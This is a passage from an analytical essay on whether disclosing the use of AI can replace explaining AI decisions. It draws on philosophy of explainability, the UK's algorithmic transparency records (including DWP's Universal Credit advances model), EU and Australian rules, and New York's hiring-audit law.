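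The standard criticism comes from Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*. They say the ideal of transparency assumes that observing a system produces insight, that insight produces knowledge, and that knowledge allows people to govern the system and hold it to account. But people may see a system without understanding it, or understand it without having power over those who run it. An organisation can also release so much material that nobody finds the important part. Ananny and Crawford would rather look across a system than inside it, at the people, institutions and machines it connects. For the lender, that would mean looking at where its data come from, how closely its staff follow the score, and what happens to complaints, as well as at the network.

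This criticism was aimed mainly at people who want to open the black box, but it applies at least as strongly to disclosure of use, which lets the public see even less. Busuioc and colleagues think the critics expect too much of transparency, which only makes hidden things visible. Courts, parliaments and regulators then have to question the information and impose consequences, and if they don't, the failure is one of accountability, not transparency. They are right about where the failure lies, but the third step still fails, because an argument that disclosure is *enough* cannot rely on courts and regulators to do the rest.

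A better defence of the third step is that the public does not have to scrutinise AI systems itself. Busuioc and colleagues compare journalists, academics and campaign groups to fire alarms, which alert those with the power to act. The SyRI case roughly fits this description, since the coalition brought a human rights case against the state that most welfare claimants could not have brought themselves. This defence answers the objection that ordinary people won't read registers. It also means registers should contain more detail, since a statistician who wants to know whether a system disadvantages migrants can learn little from a paragraph about its purpose.

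### Does the chance of being watched make organisations careful?

Floridi's claim about watching is an old idea. Ananny and Crawford quote the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in the 1790s that "the more strictly we are watched, the better we behave". By this reasoning, a register could work even while nobody is reading it, just as a speed camera can slow traffic when it contains no film.

Disclosure gives a department a financial reason to test its AI systems only if outsiders are likely enough to discover problems. Suppose that testing a fraud-detection system for bias would cost a city department €20,000, and that public exposure of a biased system would cost it €1 million. The department thinks there is a one in ten chance that an outsider will look closely at the register entry, and a one in ten chance that the outsider would then discover the bias from it. The expected cost of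 skipping the test is 0.1 × 0.1 × €1 million, or €10,000, so a department that cares only about money skips it. If outsiders could also examine the system's results, their chance of discovering the bias once they looked might rise to one in two. The expected cost of skipping the test would then be €50,000, and the department would pay for it.

Floridi is right that nobody has to be checking at any given time, because the department acts on what it expects. But if years go by and no one asks about an entry, the department will learn to expect no questions. The first probability then falls towards zero, and so does the product. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) make this point in the subtitle of *Transparent to whom?*: "no algorithmic accountability without a critical audience". Cath and Jansen add that watching those in power is often not enough to hold them to account. The work tends to fall to a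 few overburdened experts, campaigners and reporters, who in Amsterdam had been investigating the city's algorithms long before the register existed.

People who know they are being watched may also choose their words more carefully. The philosopher Onora O'Neill made this argument in her 2002 Reith Lectures, and *Transparency is Surveillance* (Nguyen, 2022) takes it up. O'Neill observed that employers may write bland, uninformative references when they know the references will become public, and that public reports may play down sensitive matters. A city department could likewise spend more effort on wording its register entry than on testing the system.

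Floridi's conclusion might be true for another reason, even if nobody is watching. Haataja and colleagues report that many government algorithms lacked basic documentation, or had documents that only the development team could see. To fill in a register entry, a department must name a responsible person, list the data and write down the risks, and it may notice a problem while doing so. This benefit would come from writing the entry rather than publishing it. None of these arguments can settle whether registers have changed how organisations behave in practice, which would have to be measured.

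### Whether people need an explanation

The fourth step claims that explanations are often unavailable and often unnecessary. The first claim is true for large language models but false for the lender, which can rerun the applicant's case with different inputs. Several philosophers support the second claim, but they want different things.

Robbins argues that calls for explainable AI wrongly attach the requirement to the system rather than to the decision it makes. Nobody expects a person to explain every decision, only those whose potential harm calls for an explanation. The same should hold for machines, so an AI system that recommends books or forecasts the weather does not have to be explainable. His example of a decision that does need an explanation is refusing a loan, and he would not allow machine learning at all for such decisions.

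His reason, the "catch" in his title, is that an explanation helps someone judge a decision only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether the stated reasons were good. But if the acceptable considerations are already known, programmers can write them into an ordinary rule-based program, which makes machine learning unnecessary.

The second half of this dilemma is unconvincing because a lender may know that income, debt and time in the job are legitimate considerations without knowing how much weight each should get. It can learn the weights from repayment records, and an explanation can then show whether the system also picked up an illegitimate consideration, such as a postcode that stands in for race. People can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones in advance. Even if Robbins were right, his argument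 would not help the case for disclosure. He would have the lender replace its network with rules it can explain, whereas under the reconstructed argument, it could keep the network and publish a notice.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability* (2020) and questions whether there is a general "black box problem". She argues that words like "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a technical method has made an algorithm interpretable. In her view, people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination or ensuring that a decision is justified, and they should look for the best way to achieve that. For example, a lender worried about discrimination can compare how its network treats similar applicants from different groups without interpreting the network's weights.

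Krishnan's advice to start from the purpose is sound, and it fits the view that opacity depends on what a person wants to know. Some purposes, however, require reasons for a particular decision. Comparing groups of applicants may show that the lender's network is fair overall, but it would not show one applicant that the lender had recorded her income wrongly. Krishnan's alternatives to interpretability also require far more than disclosing that AI is used, since someone has to examine what the system does. Not everyone would accept that good results can replace reasons, either. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman 2026) sets out reasons for requiring explainability.

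### A double standard for people and machines

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan defend a related view in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They suspect that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer who refuses an application cannot observe the brain processes that led to the refusal, and she may sincerely give a reason that played little part in it. Since society does not require her to account for those processes, it seems inconsistent to demand a full account of a network's inner workings.

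Zerilli and colleagues still think machines should give reasons. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which people explain behaviour by beliefs and goals instead of physical mechanisms. People normally justify their actions this way, and Zerilli and colleagues want similar explanations for algorithmic decisions. Telling the applicant "Your debt was too high for your income" would meet this standard, but giving her a printout of the network's weights would not. If people and machines should face the same standard, she is entitled to at least as good an answer from the network as from a loan officer. An officer who said only "I am the person who decides about loans here" would disclose her role but not her reasons, and the applicant would rightly want to hear more.

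Others think a double standard can be justified. *Algorithmic and human decision making* (Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, 2022) describes two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people, with automated transport as one example. Everyday explanations might be too weak there. If an automated car brakes hard on an empty road, a passenger may be content to hear that it "thought" there was an obstacle, but the engineer who has to prevent the same fault in thousands of other cars needs to know which part of the system produced the error. Scale also matters in lending, because a flaw in a widely used model affects everyone it scores, many more people than one prejudiced loan officer deals with.

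In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2022), Uwe Peters questions the claim that people are equally opaque. He points out that giving a reason often changes how a person behaves afterwards. A loan officer who tells an applicant that she refuses anyone with a debt above 0.5 has a motive to make that true, because colleagues can accuse her of inconsistency if she approves a similar applicant the next day. An explanation tool can report the same reason for a network's decision, but the report does not constrain the network, which may treat the next applicant quite differently. People used to human explanations may therefore trust the tool's explanation more than they should.

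Peters's objection is convincing as a comparison between an officer and a network, but a lender can partly compensate for the difference. It can adopt the stated reason as its own policy, check whether later decisions conform to it, and overrule the network when they do not. The reason then binds the lender's staff, though not the network. This takes continual work, and the lender can do it only if it has stated a reason. Merely disclosing that it uses AI does not commit a lender to treating anyone in a particular way.

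### When explanation takes the place of disclosure

Busuioc and colleagues worry that explanation is being substituted for transparency. They think lawmakers and researchers have come to equate the two, which gives organisations an excuse to keep their systems secret. They distinguish a logic of *disclosure*, in which outsiders can see the original material and judge it for themselves, from a logic of *communication*, in which the organisation describes the material but keeps it hidden. Before the AI debate, for example, the European Central Bank came under pressure to become more open. It resisted releasing raw information, and said in its annual reports that transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it. This left the bank in control of what the public learned.

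Post-hoc explanations can serve an AI company in the same way. The company builds the model, chooses the explanation method and releases the explanations, while the model itself remains a trade secret. When a decision has several accurate explanations, the company can pick the one that suits it. Busuioc and colleagues also cite research in which a model's owners could manipulate explanations to hide its biases from auditors. They found the same logic in the European Union's draft AI Act, which relied heavily on providers to report their own failures and gave affected people no way to complain to the supervisory authorities. Legislators added a right to complain before adopting the law in 2024.

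Busuioc and colleagues mean much more by disclosure than saying where AI is used, so their argument supports disclosing instead of explaining less than it first seems to. They want courts, regulators and sometimes the public to see source code, training data and design choices, and they want public authorities to insist on this when they buy AI systems. An ordinary register entry counts as communication under their distinction, because the organisation that runs the system selects the facts and writes the text. They make the same point about the EU's planned public database of high-risk systems, whose contents the providers would choose and curate. They do not want to abolish explanations either, and they value accessible information about how a model works as long as someone can check it.

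Their contrast between seeing and being told is less clear than they suggest. A company that releases training data has still decided which data to collect and how to label them, and outsiders can learn very little from a file of weights until someone analyses it. But expert outsiders can run a released model on cases they choose, which they cannot do with a description. When journalists and scientists studied COMPAS, they had to reconstruct parts of it by guesswork because its owner kept it secret, which made their disagreement about whether it was racially biased hard to resolve.

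A loan applicant has to take the lender's word for the letter explaining her refusal, just as she does for the notice that the lender uses AI. The lender wrote both, and she has no access to the model. An auditor with that access could check the letter within minutes.

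## How complete are public disclosures of AI use, and what do they change?

UK government departments have to publish a description of each algorithmic tool that helps them make decisions about the public. They use a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and the Government Digital Service, which runs the scheme, posts the finished records on the government's website. These records are a fairer test of how much people can learn from disclosure than Helsinki's and Amsterdam's 2020 registers, because UK departments are supposed to list every tool that meets the rules, whereas the two cities chose what to include.

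A record has two tiers, which the official in charge of algorithmic transparency described to the Open Government Partnership, an international group that promotes openness in government. Tier one is a short description of what the tool does and why. Tier two covers the technical specifications and the data in much more detail.

### One record, field by field

New claimants of Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance before their first payment and repay it out of later ones. An advance is in effect a small loan, so a claimant whom the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) turns down is in much the same position as the loan applicant. DWP uses a machine learning model to pick out requests for staff to check for fraud, and its record for this model is titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

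| Part of the record | What DWP discloses | Which of the applicant's questions it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Description and purpose | a model assesses the fraud risk of requests before payment; DWP used to require face-to-face checks | Was AI used? |
| Owner and supplier | a DWP unit runs the model, with no outside supplier | none |
| Place in the process | an employee reviews each flagged request and decides | Was AI used? |
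| Frequency and scale of use | withheld | none |
| Type of model | a classifier that outputs a probability of fraud; name, version and architecture withheld | What kind of system was it? |
| Performance | about three times as effective as random selection at finding high-risk requests | none |
| Data | "claim characteristics" and the outcomes of earlier advances; twelve other fields withheld | On what data? (barely) |
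| Sensitive attributes | a link to a separate fairness assessment | On what data? (only through the link) |
| Appeals | the usual appeal against a payment decision | none |
| Risks | "minimal concerns" about discrimination or unfair treatment | none |

Nothing in the record helps a claimant find out why DWP refused her claim or what would have changed the result. In 17 fields, DWP cites only section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets public bodies withhold information that could hamper law enforcement. Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because a fraudster who knew which details of a claim raised the score could alter them. It is harder to see how knowing the model's version number or the amount of data behind it would help anyone cheat it.

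The record is incomplete even about whether AI was used. DWP mixes the requests that the model flags with a random control group, and the employee who reviews them sees no risk rating and is not told which requests the model flagged. This is a sensible precaution, because a reviewer who knew the model had flagged a request might simply agree with it. But it also means that an employee who refused a claimant could not tell her whether the model had flagged her request.

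DWP's record does not give the share of requests that staff refuse in the random group, so a reader can't tell from the performance figure how many flagged claimants are held up needlessly. If staff refuse 2 in 100 requests in the random group, they would refuse 6 in 100 of those flagged by a model three times as effective, and the other 94 claimants would have been held up for no reason. If staff refuse 20 in 100 in the random group, they would refuse 60 in 100 of the flagged requests, and 40 claimants would have been held up for no reason. DWP does disclose that the median delay for flagged requests that staff later approve is one day longer than for requests that go through automatically.

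The record links to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment* (2025), which contains more about discrimination. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes the assessment's finding that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals. A higher referral rate does not by itself prove unfairness, which also depends on how many of the requests in each group were fraudulent. In the record, DWP repeats the assessment's conclusion that there are "minimal concerns" but omits the next statement, that it will retrain the model because this could reduce inconsistencies in the measured disparities. DWP may have retrained the model by the time it published the record, but a reader cannot tell.

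DWP also published the record late, on 16 December 2025, although it had used the model since around 2022, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel. A written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* describes the model as the only machine learning model that DWP was using at scale in 2025, so the department can hardly have overlooked it.

In January 2025 a member of the public asked DWP for a list of the tools it planned to record. DWP refused because it intended to publish the information eventually, and later argued that it wanted to do so "at a time of its own choosing". In ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2025), the Information Commissioner, who oversees freedom of information in the UK, noted that some of the tools were already in use and that the request was only for their names. In September he ordered DWP to release the list.

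### Which tools departments have to record

The UK government made its algorithmic transparency standard mandatory for its departments on 6 February 2024. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), which set out the details that December, covers all central departments, as well as public agencies that provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. These bodies must record any tool that either significantly influences decisions affecting members of the public or interacts with the public directly. The requirement applies from the pilot stage.

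Whether a tool falls under the rules depends on its use rather than its technology. Civil servants do not have to record a program that turns handwriting into text if they use it to digitise an archive, but they do if they use it to read application forms, because people with unusual handwriting might be refused more often. Departments must record chatbots for the public, but not those for their own IT support. Statistical models that inform general policy are also exempt, even though a policy can affect more people than any single decision.

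The policy defines an algorithmic tool as one that uses "complex algorithms", which might let a department leave out something as simple as Robodebt's income averaging. In practice, departments have recorded fairly simple tools, such as a pension calculator listed in a press release from DSIT (2024), the technology department. The UK repository is therefore broader than a register of machine learning would be, and some of its entries could describe systems made entirely of hand-written rules.

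Departments do not have to publish anything they could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act. The policy favours giving a vaguer answer, such as a general description of the type of data instead of a list of sources. DWP went further and withheld whole fields. Under the policy, a department may omit an entire record only when it could not even confirm that the tool exists, which is expected to be rare. The policy also discourages overusing commercial secrecy, since companies that sell tools for public decisions should expect some openness about them.

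The rule greatly increased the number of records. In May 2025 the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 59 records, 53 of them published in the previous twelve months. Only six had appeared before then, although the standard had existed since November 2021 and had already been mandatory for some months. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, puts the total at 125 by April 2026. *Document type*, a page of technical documentation for the government's website, gives a later count of 155. Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an undated private collection, has 136 records from 73 public bodies, with no more than six from any one body.

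These totals do not show how complete the repository is, because nobody knows how many tools there are. In *Government Departments*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Murray (2026) acknowledged that no single reporting system counts every AI tool in use. The Government Digital Service says that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for every tool they had identified by the previous March. But departments identified the tools themselves, and the claim excludes their associated agencies. Officials have also given different counts of the records. The Government Digital Service reported 59 in May 2025, but in November Murray (2025), in *Public Sector*, told Parliament that there were "over 36".

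The standard is government policy, not law. Murray explained that the government enforces it by requiring teams to promise to publish a record before they can get money for a tool. That should work for new tools, but it gives the government less leverage over tools that departments have already paid for.

### Other registers and duties to give notice

Two other national lists are several times as long as the UK's. The Dutch government opened a register of algorithms in December 2022, and the US government publishes an inventory of its agencies' uses of AI. The 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700 uses, 227 of which agencies classed as affecting people's rights or safety. The length of a list is a poor measure of openness, because American agencies also list internal tools, many of which UK departments may leave out, and one agency may use several entries for what another describes in one.

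A register helps only people who look for it. Several rules therefore require organisations to tell people about AI when it affects them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has had a principle on transparency and explainability since 2019. Governments have endorsed it, but courts cannot enforce it. Under it, organisations should tell people when they are interacting with AI and, where feasible and useful, give plain information about the data and logic behind an output so that those affected can understand it. The OECD thus treats notice and explanation as parts of one principle and does not offer notice as a replacement for explanation.

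Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act makes part of this binding. Companies that build systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots, must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The article also requires deepfakes to be labelled and people to be told when a system is used to recognise their emotions. It would cover the airline chatbot that did not disclose that it was AI, but not help the loan applicant, because the lender's network scores her form without interacting with her.

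She would get her notice under a separate rule on high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring. The rule requires anyone who uses such a system to make or support decisions about people to inform them, but the EU has postponed it. According to the *National Law Review* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems, including credit scoring, and August 2028 for others.

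The Act also provides for a public database of high-risk systems. Companies that build these systems must register them, and so must public authorities that use them. A private lender that buys its system from a supplier does not have to register its use, so an applicant could find the product in the database without learning which lenders rely on it. The Act also puts entries on policing, migration and border control in a section that the public cannot see, which creates the same gap on law enforcement that Cath and Jansen had complained about in the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers.

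### How well organisations comply

Since February 2025, most Australian federal agencies have had to publish a statement about their use of AI. For *AI Transparency in Practice*, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) searched for these statements six months after the deadline. They found no public list of the statements or of the agencies required to write one. The government recommends linking to the statement from the agency's main menu, but few were linked there. The researchers collected 110 statements by searching with their own software, then going through each agency's website by hand, and adding some that officials told them about.

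The Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, later gave Weatherall and colleagues a list of 92 agencies, all of which it believed had complied. One had stopped operating in 2014, and the researchers could find no website or statement for it. They also identified 30 bodies that might fall under the policy but for which they could find no statement, including the central bank and the agency that runs disability insurance. The Digital Transformation Agency considered those bodies out of scope, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), so the dispute is partly about whom the policy binds. The list is not public, which makes the dispute much harder to settle.

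Many of the published statements contain very little information. In 14 of the 110, the agency said it used no AI, and in another five Weatherall and colleagues could not tell whether it did. The online safety regulator, for example, wrote only that it "may employ AI" for various purposes. Fourteen agencies did not address human oversight, although seven of them used AI.

Another 19 repeated or paraphrased the wording of the government's own standard. The Treasury wrote that it had no AI that the public might directly interact with, or that might significantly affect them, without human intervention. That would be true whether the Treasury used no AI that affects the public or used a system to recommend the outcome of every case, with an official approving each recommendation. Weatherall and colleagues call this "literal compliance" and blame the standard for combining several different questions.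 A few agencies did much better under the same rules. The patent and trade mark office described a fully automated tool that the public uses to check trade marks, and the Australian Research Council gave the name, phone number and email address of the official responsible for AI.

A second Australian review shows that a disclosure rule limited to AI can miss other automated decisions. The country's Information Commissioner examined 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that only four disclosed that they do so. One agency's AI statement said that it used no AI without human oversight, yet its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement may still have been accurate, since a fee calculator need not be AI. The Commissioner recommends that agencies disclose every kind of automated decision,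 from simple calculators to machine learning.

Australia's rule on AI statements is only a policy, but the Commissioner was checking agencies against duties in the country's Freedom of Information Act, so a law does not guarantee disclosure either. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that an employer may use such a tool only if someone has audited it for bias within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites research by Groves and colleagues showing that only 19 audits appeared in the first six months.

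For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under it. The paper's title refers to this problem. A job seeker who finds no notice cannot tell whether the employer uses no such software, thinks the law does not apply, or is ignoring it.

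In December 2025, an audit by the New York State Comptroller confirmed that the city department that enforces the law was missing possible violations. Among 32 companies, the state's auditors found 17 possible cases of non-compliance where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's guide for companies, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A statement from his office, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that the department had particular trouble with employers that did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. Disclosure laws are hard to enforce because companies that disclose nothing leave little evidence that they broke the law.

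The city government's own disclosures have a similar weakness. In September 2026, Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) described another state audit, which examined the city's reliance on its agencies to report their own AI tools. A city spokesman noted that the latest annual report documented a record number of tools. As with the growing UK repository, the increase is welcome but doesn't show how many tools are missing from the list.

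### What disclosure does to trust and understanding

Governments usually justify these schemes as a way to build public trust. But a disclosure can increase people's trust in a system, help them understand it, or lead the organisation to make better decisions, and it may do any of these without the others. If a benefit claimant learns from DWP's fairness assessment that the model refers foreigners more often, she understands the system better but may trust it less. DWP's decisions stay the same unless it changes the model or how staff review cases.

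The UK government asked the public about disclosure before it designed its standard. For BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), researchers recruited 36 people with varying trust in institutions and experience with technology, and 32 completed the study. Over about four weeks, the participants discussed the use of algorithms in parking, recruitment and policing, online and in video groups of six, and designed the information they would like to see. Nearly all were unaware at the start that public bodies used algorithms.

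Participants in BritainThinks' research wanted public bodies to publish everything, but few expected to read it unless something went wrong for them. They assumed that journalists and researchers would read it for them. BritainThinks concluded that publishing information was unlikely to have much effect on public knowledge or trust, because few people would know to look for it. Signs, letters and local announcements would have more effect, especially where people had a lot to lose. Participants thought such a notice should first describe the algorithm, say why the organisation uses it and explain how to ask a question.

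These are the expectations of a small group that BritainThinks did not choose to be representative, not measured effects. By the end, participants rated their understanding of the subject at 7.9 out of 10 on average, though a self-rating is not a test of understanding. The rating suggests that people with no background can follow the subject, but only after weeks of paid, guided discussion. Someone who comes across a record on the government's website gets no such help.

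The results fit the two tiers of the UK standard quite well, but they fit its use of a repository less well, because participants wanted the most important facts to reach people before or during their contact with the algorithm. A DWP claimant who has never heard of the repository will not find DWP's record there, however clearly it is written.

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen compared two forms of transparency experimentally. Participants read about an official who used an algorithm either to refuse a visa or to flag someone for suspected welfare fraud. Grimmelikhuijsen varied whether outsiders could access the algorithm and whether the person received an explanation of the decision. Explanation had a stronger effect than access on how trustworthy participants found the decision. Part of the effect extended to how trustworthy they found the official,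 but the results differed between the two scenarios.

This counts against the idea that disclosure can replace explanation, at least if the aim is trust. The experiment did not compare telling people about an algorithm with not telling them, because participants rating an algorithm already knew there was one. Participants were also judging someone else's imaginary case. The experiment measured whether an explanation increased their trust, not whether it helped them spot a bad decision, and a fluent but false explanation might have increased their trust just as much.

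Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that disclosing AI use can reduce trust. *The transparency dilemma* (2025) reports thirteen experiments in which more than 5,000 participants judged people or organisations, such as professors who grade papers, managers who write messages and funds that invest money. Participants consistently trusted those who disclosed using AI for their work less than those who did not. In the grading example, students' trust fell by about 16%. Participants seemed to see work done with AI as less legitimate, and it made little difference whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the use of AI.

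For an organisation that cares about its reputation, the decision to disclose its use of AI then depends on the risk of being found out. Suppose it would lose one unit of trust by admitting the use and two if someone else exposed it. It does better by staying silent as long as the chance of exposure is below one half. That chance appears to have been low for New York's employers, since the city department found one possible violation where the state's auditors found 17. A voluntary register would therefore tend to attract the organisations with the least to lose from disclosure.

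These experiments mostly concern people who use AI to help with their own work, so the effect may be larger or smaller for a benefits office or a lender. Lower trust is also not necessarily a bad result. If students have good reason to doubt that a program can grade essays, a disclosure that makes them doubt it is useful. An experiment that measures only how much people trust someone cannot show whether that trust is justified.

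*The Politics of Using AI in Policy Implementation*, by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv, tests whether experience or information changes people's views on government use of AI. Margalit and Raviv hired about 1,500 people for a real online job, randomly assigned them an AI or a human boss, and gave some of them information about AI. Having an AI boss did little to change the workers' opinions on whether governments should use AI, while information had a larger effect. So people may learn less about an AI system from being subject to it than one might think, and may need to be told about it. But the experiment gave people information chosen to bear on the policy question, which a register entry may not contain. It also measured opinions about policy, not the ability to understand or challenge a decision.

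The UK's Government Digital Service reports that in March 2026 it analysed the government's published records to determine how well they increase public understanding and trust. It says this provided "insights" for future reporting but gives no results. Its short description mentions the records but not their readers. Analysing the text could show whether a record is clear and complete. To learn whether it raised understanding or trust, the service would have to ask people who had read it and compare them with people who had not.

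### Whether disclosure leads to better decisions

None of these studies measured whether organisations make better decisions once they have to disclose their use of AI, so they do not test Floridi's suggestion that the mere chance of being watched improves decisions. The DWP model shows why this would be hard to test. The department checked the model for unfair treatment and announced that it would retrain it, which is the kind of improvement that disclosure should bring about. But it announced this in July 2025, five months before it published the record, so the finished record cannot have been the cause. Knowing that it would eventually have to publish one may have contributed, as may years of pressure from campaigners.

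Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* announces a report by the civil liberties group, which says the DWP model profiled around one million people in a year and calls it "riddled with algorithmic bias". The campaigners needed more information than the published record contains, and had obtained internal documents. They say DWP went to court to keep some details secret. DWP sees little cause for concern. Someone with only the published record could not judge between them, because it leaves out the scale of use and most of the facts about the data.

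The government introduced the UK standard in phases, which might have allowed a better test. The main departments had to publish records first, followed by smaller departments and other public bodies. Researchers could compare how often staff or tribunals overturned decisions in bodies that had published their records and in those that had not yet done so. They would have to account for differences between the tools used by large departments and small agencies. They would also need each tool's error rates from before and after publication, but DWP's record gives the model's performance only as a multiple of an unstated rate.

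## What does a person still not know once the use of AI is disclosed?

Suppose the lender discloses far more than DWP did. Every application form states that a neural network scores applications using income, debt and time in current job. The lender names the person responsible, describes the repayment records it used to train the network, and publishes how often the network is wrong. The applicant reads all this and applies for a loan, and the lender refuses it.

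A loan applicant who receives the disclosure knows that the lender used AI, what kind of system it was and what data went into it. But every applicant gets the same form, so she still can't find a mistake in her file, tell whether a forbidden factor counted against her, decide what to change, or judge whether the lender had acceptable grounds for its decision.

### What the applicant still cannot do

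Suppose she owes 0.5, but the lender recorded 0.6 because its files still include a credit card she has paid off. With the right figure she would have scored 0.5, above the required 0.3. She knows from the form that debt counts, but not that her file contains the wrong number. A copy of her data would reveal the error, but would not always show whether it mattered. If the lender had instead recorded her time in job as 0.2 when it was really 0.4, correcting it would have left her score at 0.2, still below the requirement. To know whether a mistake is worth contesting, she also needs some account of the decision.

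Forbidden factors are harder to detect. The lender can truthfully state that its network doesn't use an applicant's sex, but a permitted input may partly stand in for it. Suppose a woman has recently started a new job after several years at home with her children. Her income is 0.2, her debt 0.15 and her time in job 0.04, so she scores 0.29 and the lender refuses her. With a time in job of 0.1, she would have scored 0.35 and been approved. If women more often have short times in job for this reason, the network may put them at a disadvantage as a group. For the original applicant, time in job made no difference to the result. Neither applicant can learn from the form whether it mattered in their case. Even an accurate account of one refusal would only raise the suspicion of discrimination, because confirming it would require comparing the results of many men and women.

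The list of inputs doesn't tell the original applicant what to change either. She may wait until she has been in her job longer, which would not help, instead of paying off a little of her debt.

Finally, she may object to the grounds for the decision. For incomes and debts close to hers, the score is four times income minus three times debt, but she can know this formula and still not know why these weights and this threshold should decide who gets a loan.

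### What a court could not verify

A court can be in a similar position to the applicant. The existence of SyRI, the Dutch system for finding possible welfare fraud, was public. Legislation set out its purpose and listed 17 categories of data that agencies could link, including people's debts, benefits, education and housing. But the government withheld the risk model and the indicators it used, arguing that people might otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection.

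In the District Court of The Hague, the claimants said they suspected that SyRI used data mining and deep learning, whereas the government described it as a simple decision tree. The court said in its February 2020 judgment that it could not check the government's description, because the government had given it no verifiable information about the model. Agencies had used SyRI only in what they regarded as problem neighbourhoods, and the court could not tell whether they had done enough to prevent bias against poorer people and migrants. The agencies also did not have to tell people individually that SyRI had flagged them.

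The court found that the legislation had too few safeguards to justify the intrusion into people's private lives, partly because outsiders could not check the system. It did not find that SyRI was biased or inaccurate. The judges knew that SyRI existed, what it was for and what kinds of data it could use, but they could not say how it worked. If the government's description was true, secrecy was the only obstacle, and an expert with access to the decision tree could have followed it.

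### Vredenburgh's right to explanation

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT to improve its schools. The model rated teachers and helped the city decide whom to dismiss. Dismissed teachers knew about the model but could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, who taught mathematics, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people like Bax have a moral right to an answer.

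Vredenburgh bases this right on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to influence the rules that govern them, plan their lives to meet those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. An interest grounds a right only if it is weighty, widespread and under threat, if the right protects it better than the alternatives, and if the burden is tolerable for everyone. She limits her argument to hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid, either because the institutions have power over them or because they distribute important goods, such as credit.

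One alternative is to give people evidence of wrongdoing without an explanation. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, a young man with bipolar disorder who applied for several low-skilled jobs and got none. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw that this might be disability discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people with the same evidence would not have known what to do with it. Similarly, someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score may not realise that the employer was using the score to measure trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful measure.

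Vredenburgh wants decision-makers to provide two kinds of explanation. A *normative* explanation states the rule and the main reasons in its favour. A *causal* explanation describes what generally produces the outcomes that the rule rewards. The lender might say that it favours people whose income is high relative to their debt, because they repay more often, and describe what tends to help people repay. Vredenburgh also wants people to have free expert help, like the help a welfare caseworker gives.

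She designed these explanations to answer the objection that tailoring explanations to each person could be very expensive, and that simple ones may be too crude to be useful while accurate ones may be too complex to understand. A general account of the rules is cheaper, and an expert can help people apply it. When a high-stakes system distributes harms or entitlements, she would rule out procedures so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to meet the rules.

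This answer leaves out some of what the applicant needs, because a general account of lending rules would not reveal that the lender recorded 0.6 instead of 0.5, or how much debt would have been acceptable. Vredenburgh allows for more personalised explanations where credit is especially important to people's lives, and a free adviser could find the error if the lender had to show her the file. The cost objection is weak for this lender anyway, since it can rerun an application with different figures almost for free.

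Other philosophers reject the right itself. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that an explanation is in most cases superfluous, impossible to obtain or not the best way to secure what matters. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a general right. They also think that defenders of the right have no good reason to demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for comparable policies.

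They are right that an explanation is only a means to an end, but the rarity of errors is a weak argument against a right to check for them. Shops give every customer a receipt even though few receipts contain errors, because customers cannot know beforehand whether theirs will contain one. Whether the right is worth having depends on how much each explanation costs to produce and how many errors the right would catch. Their objection is therefore stronger against explaining a large language model's output than against explaining the lender's score.

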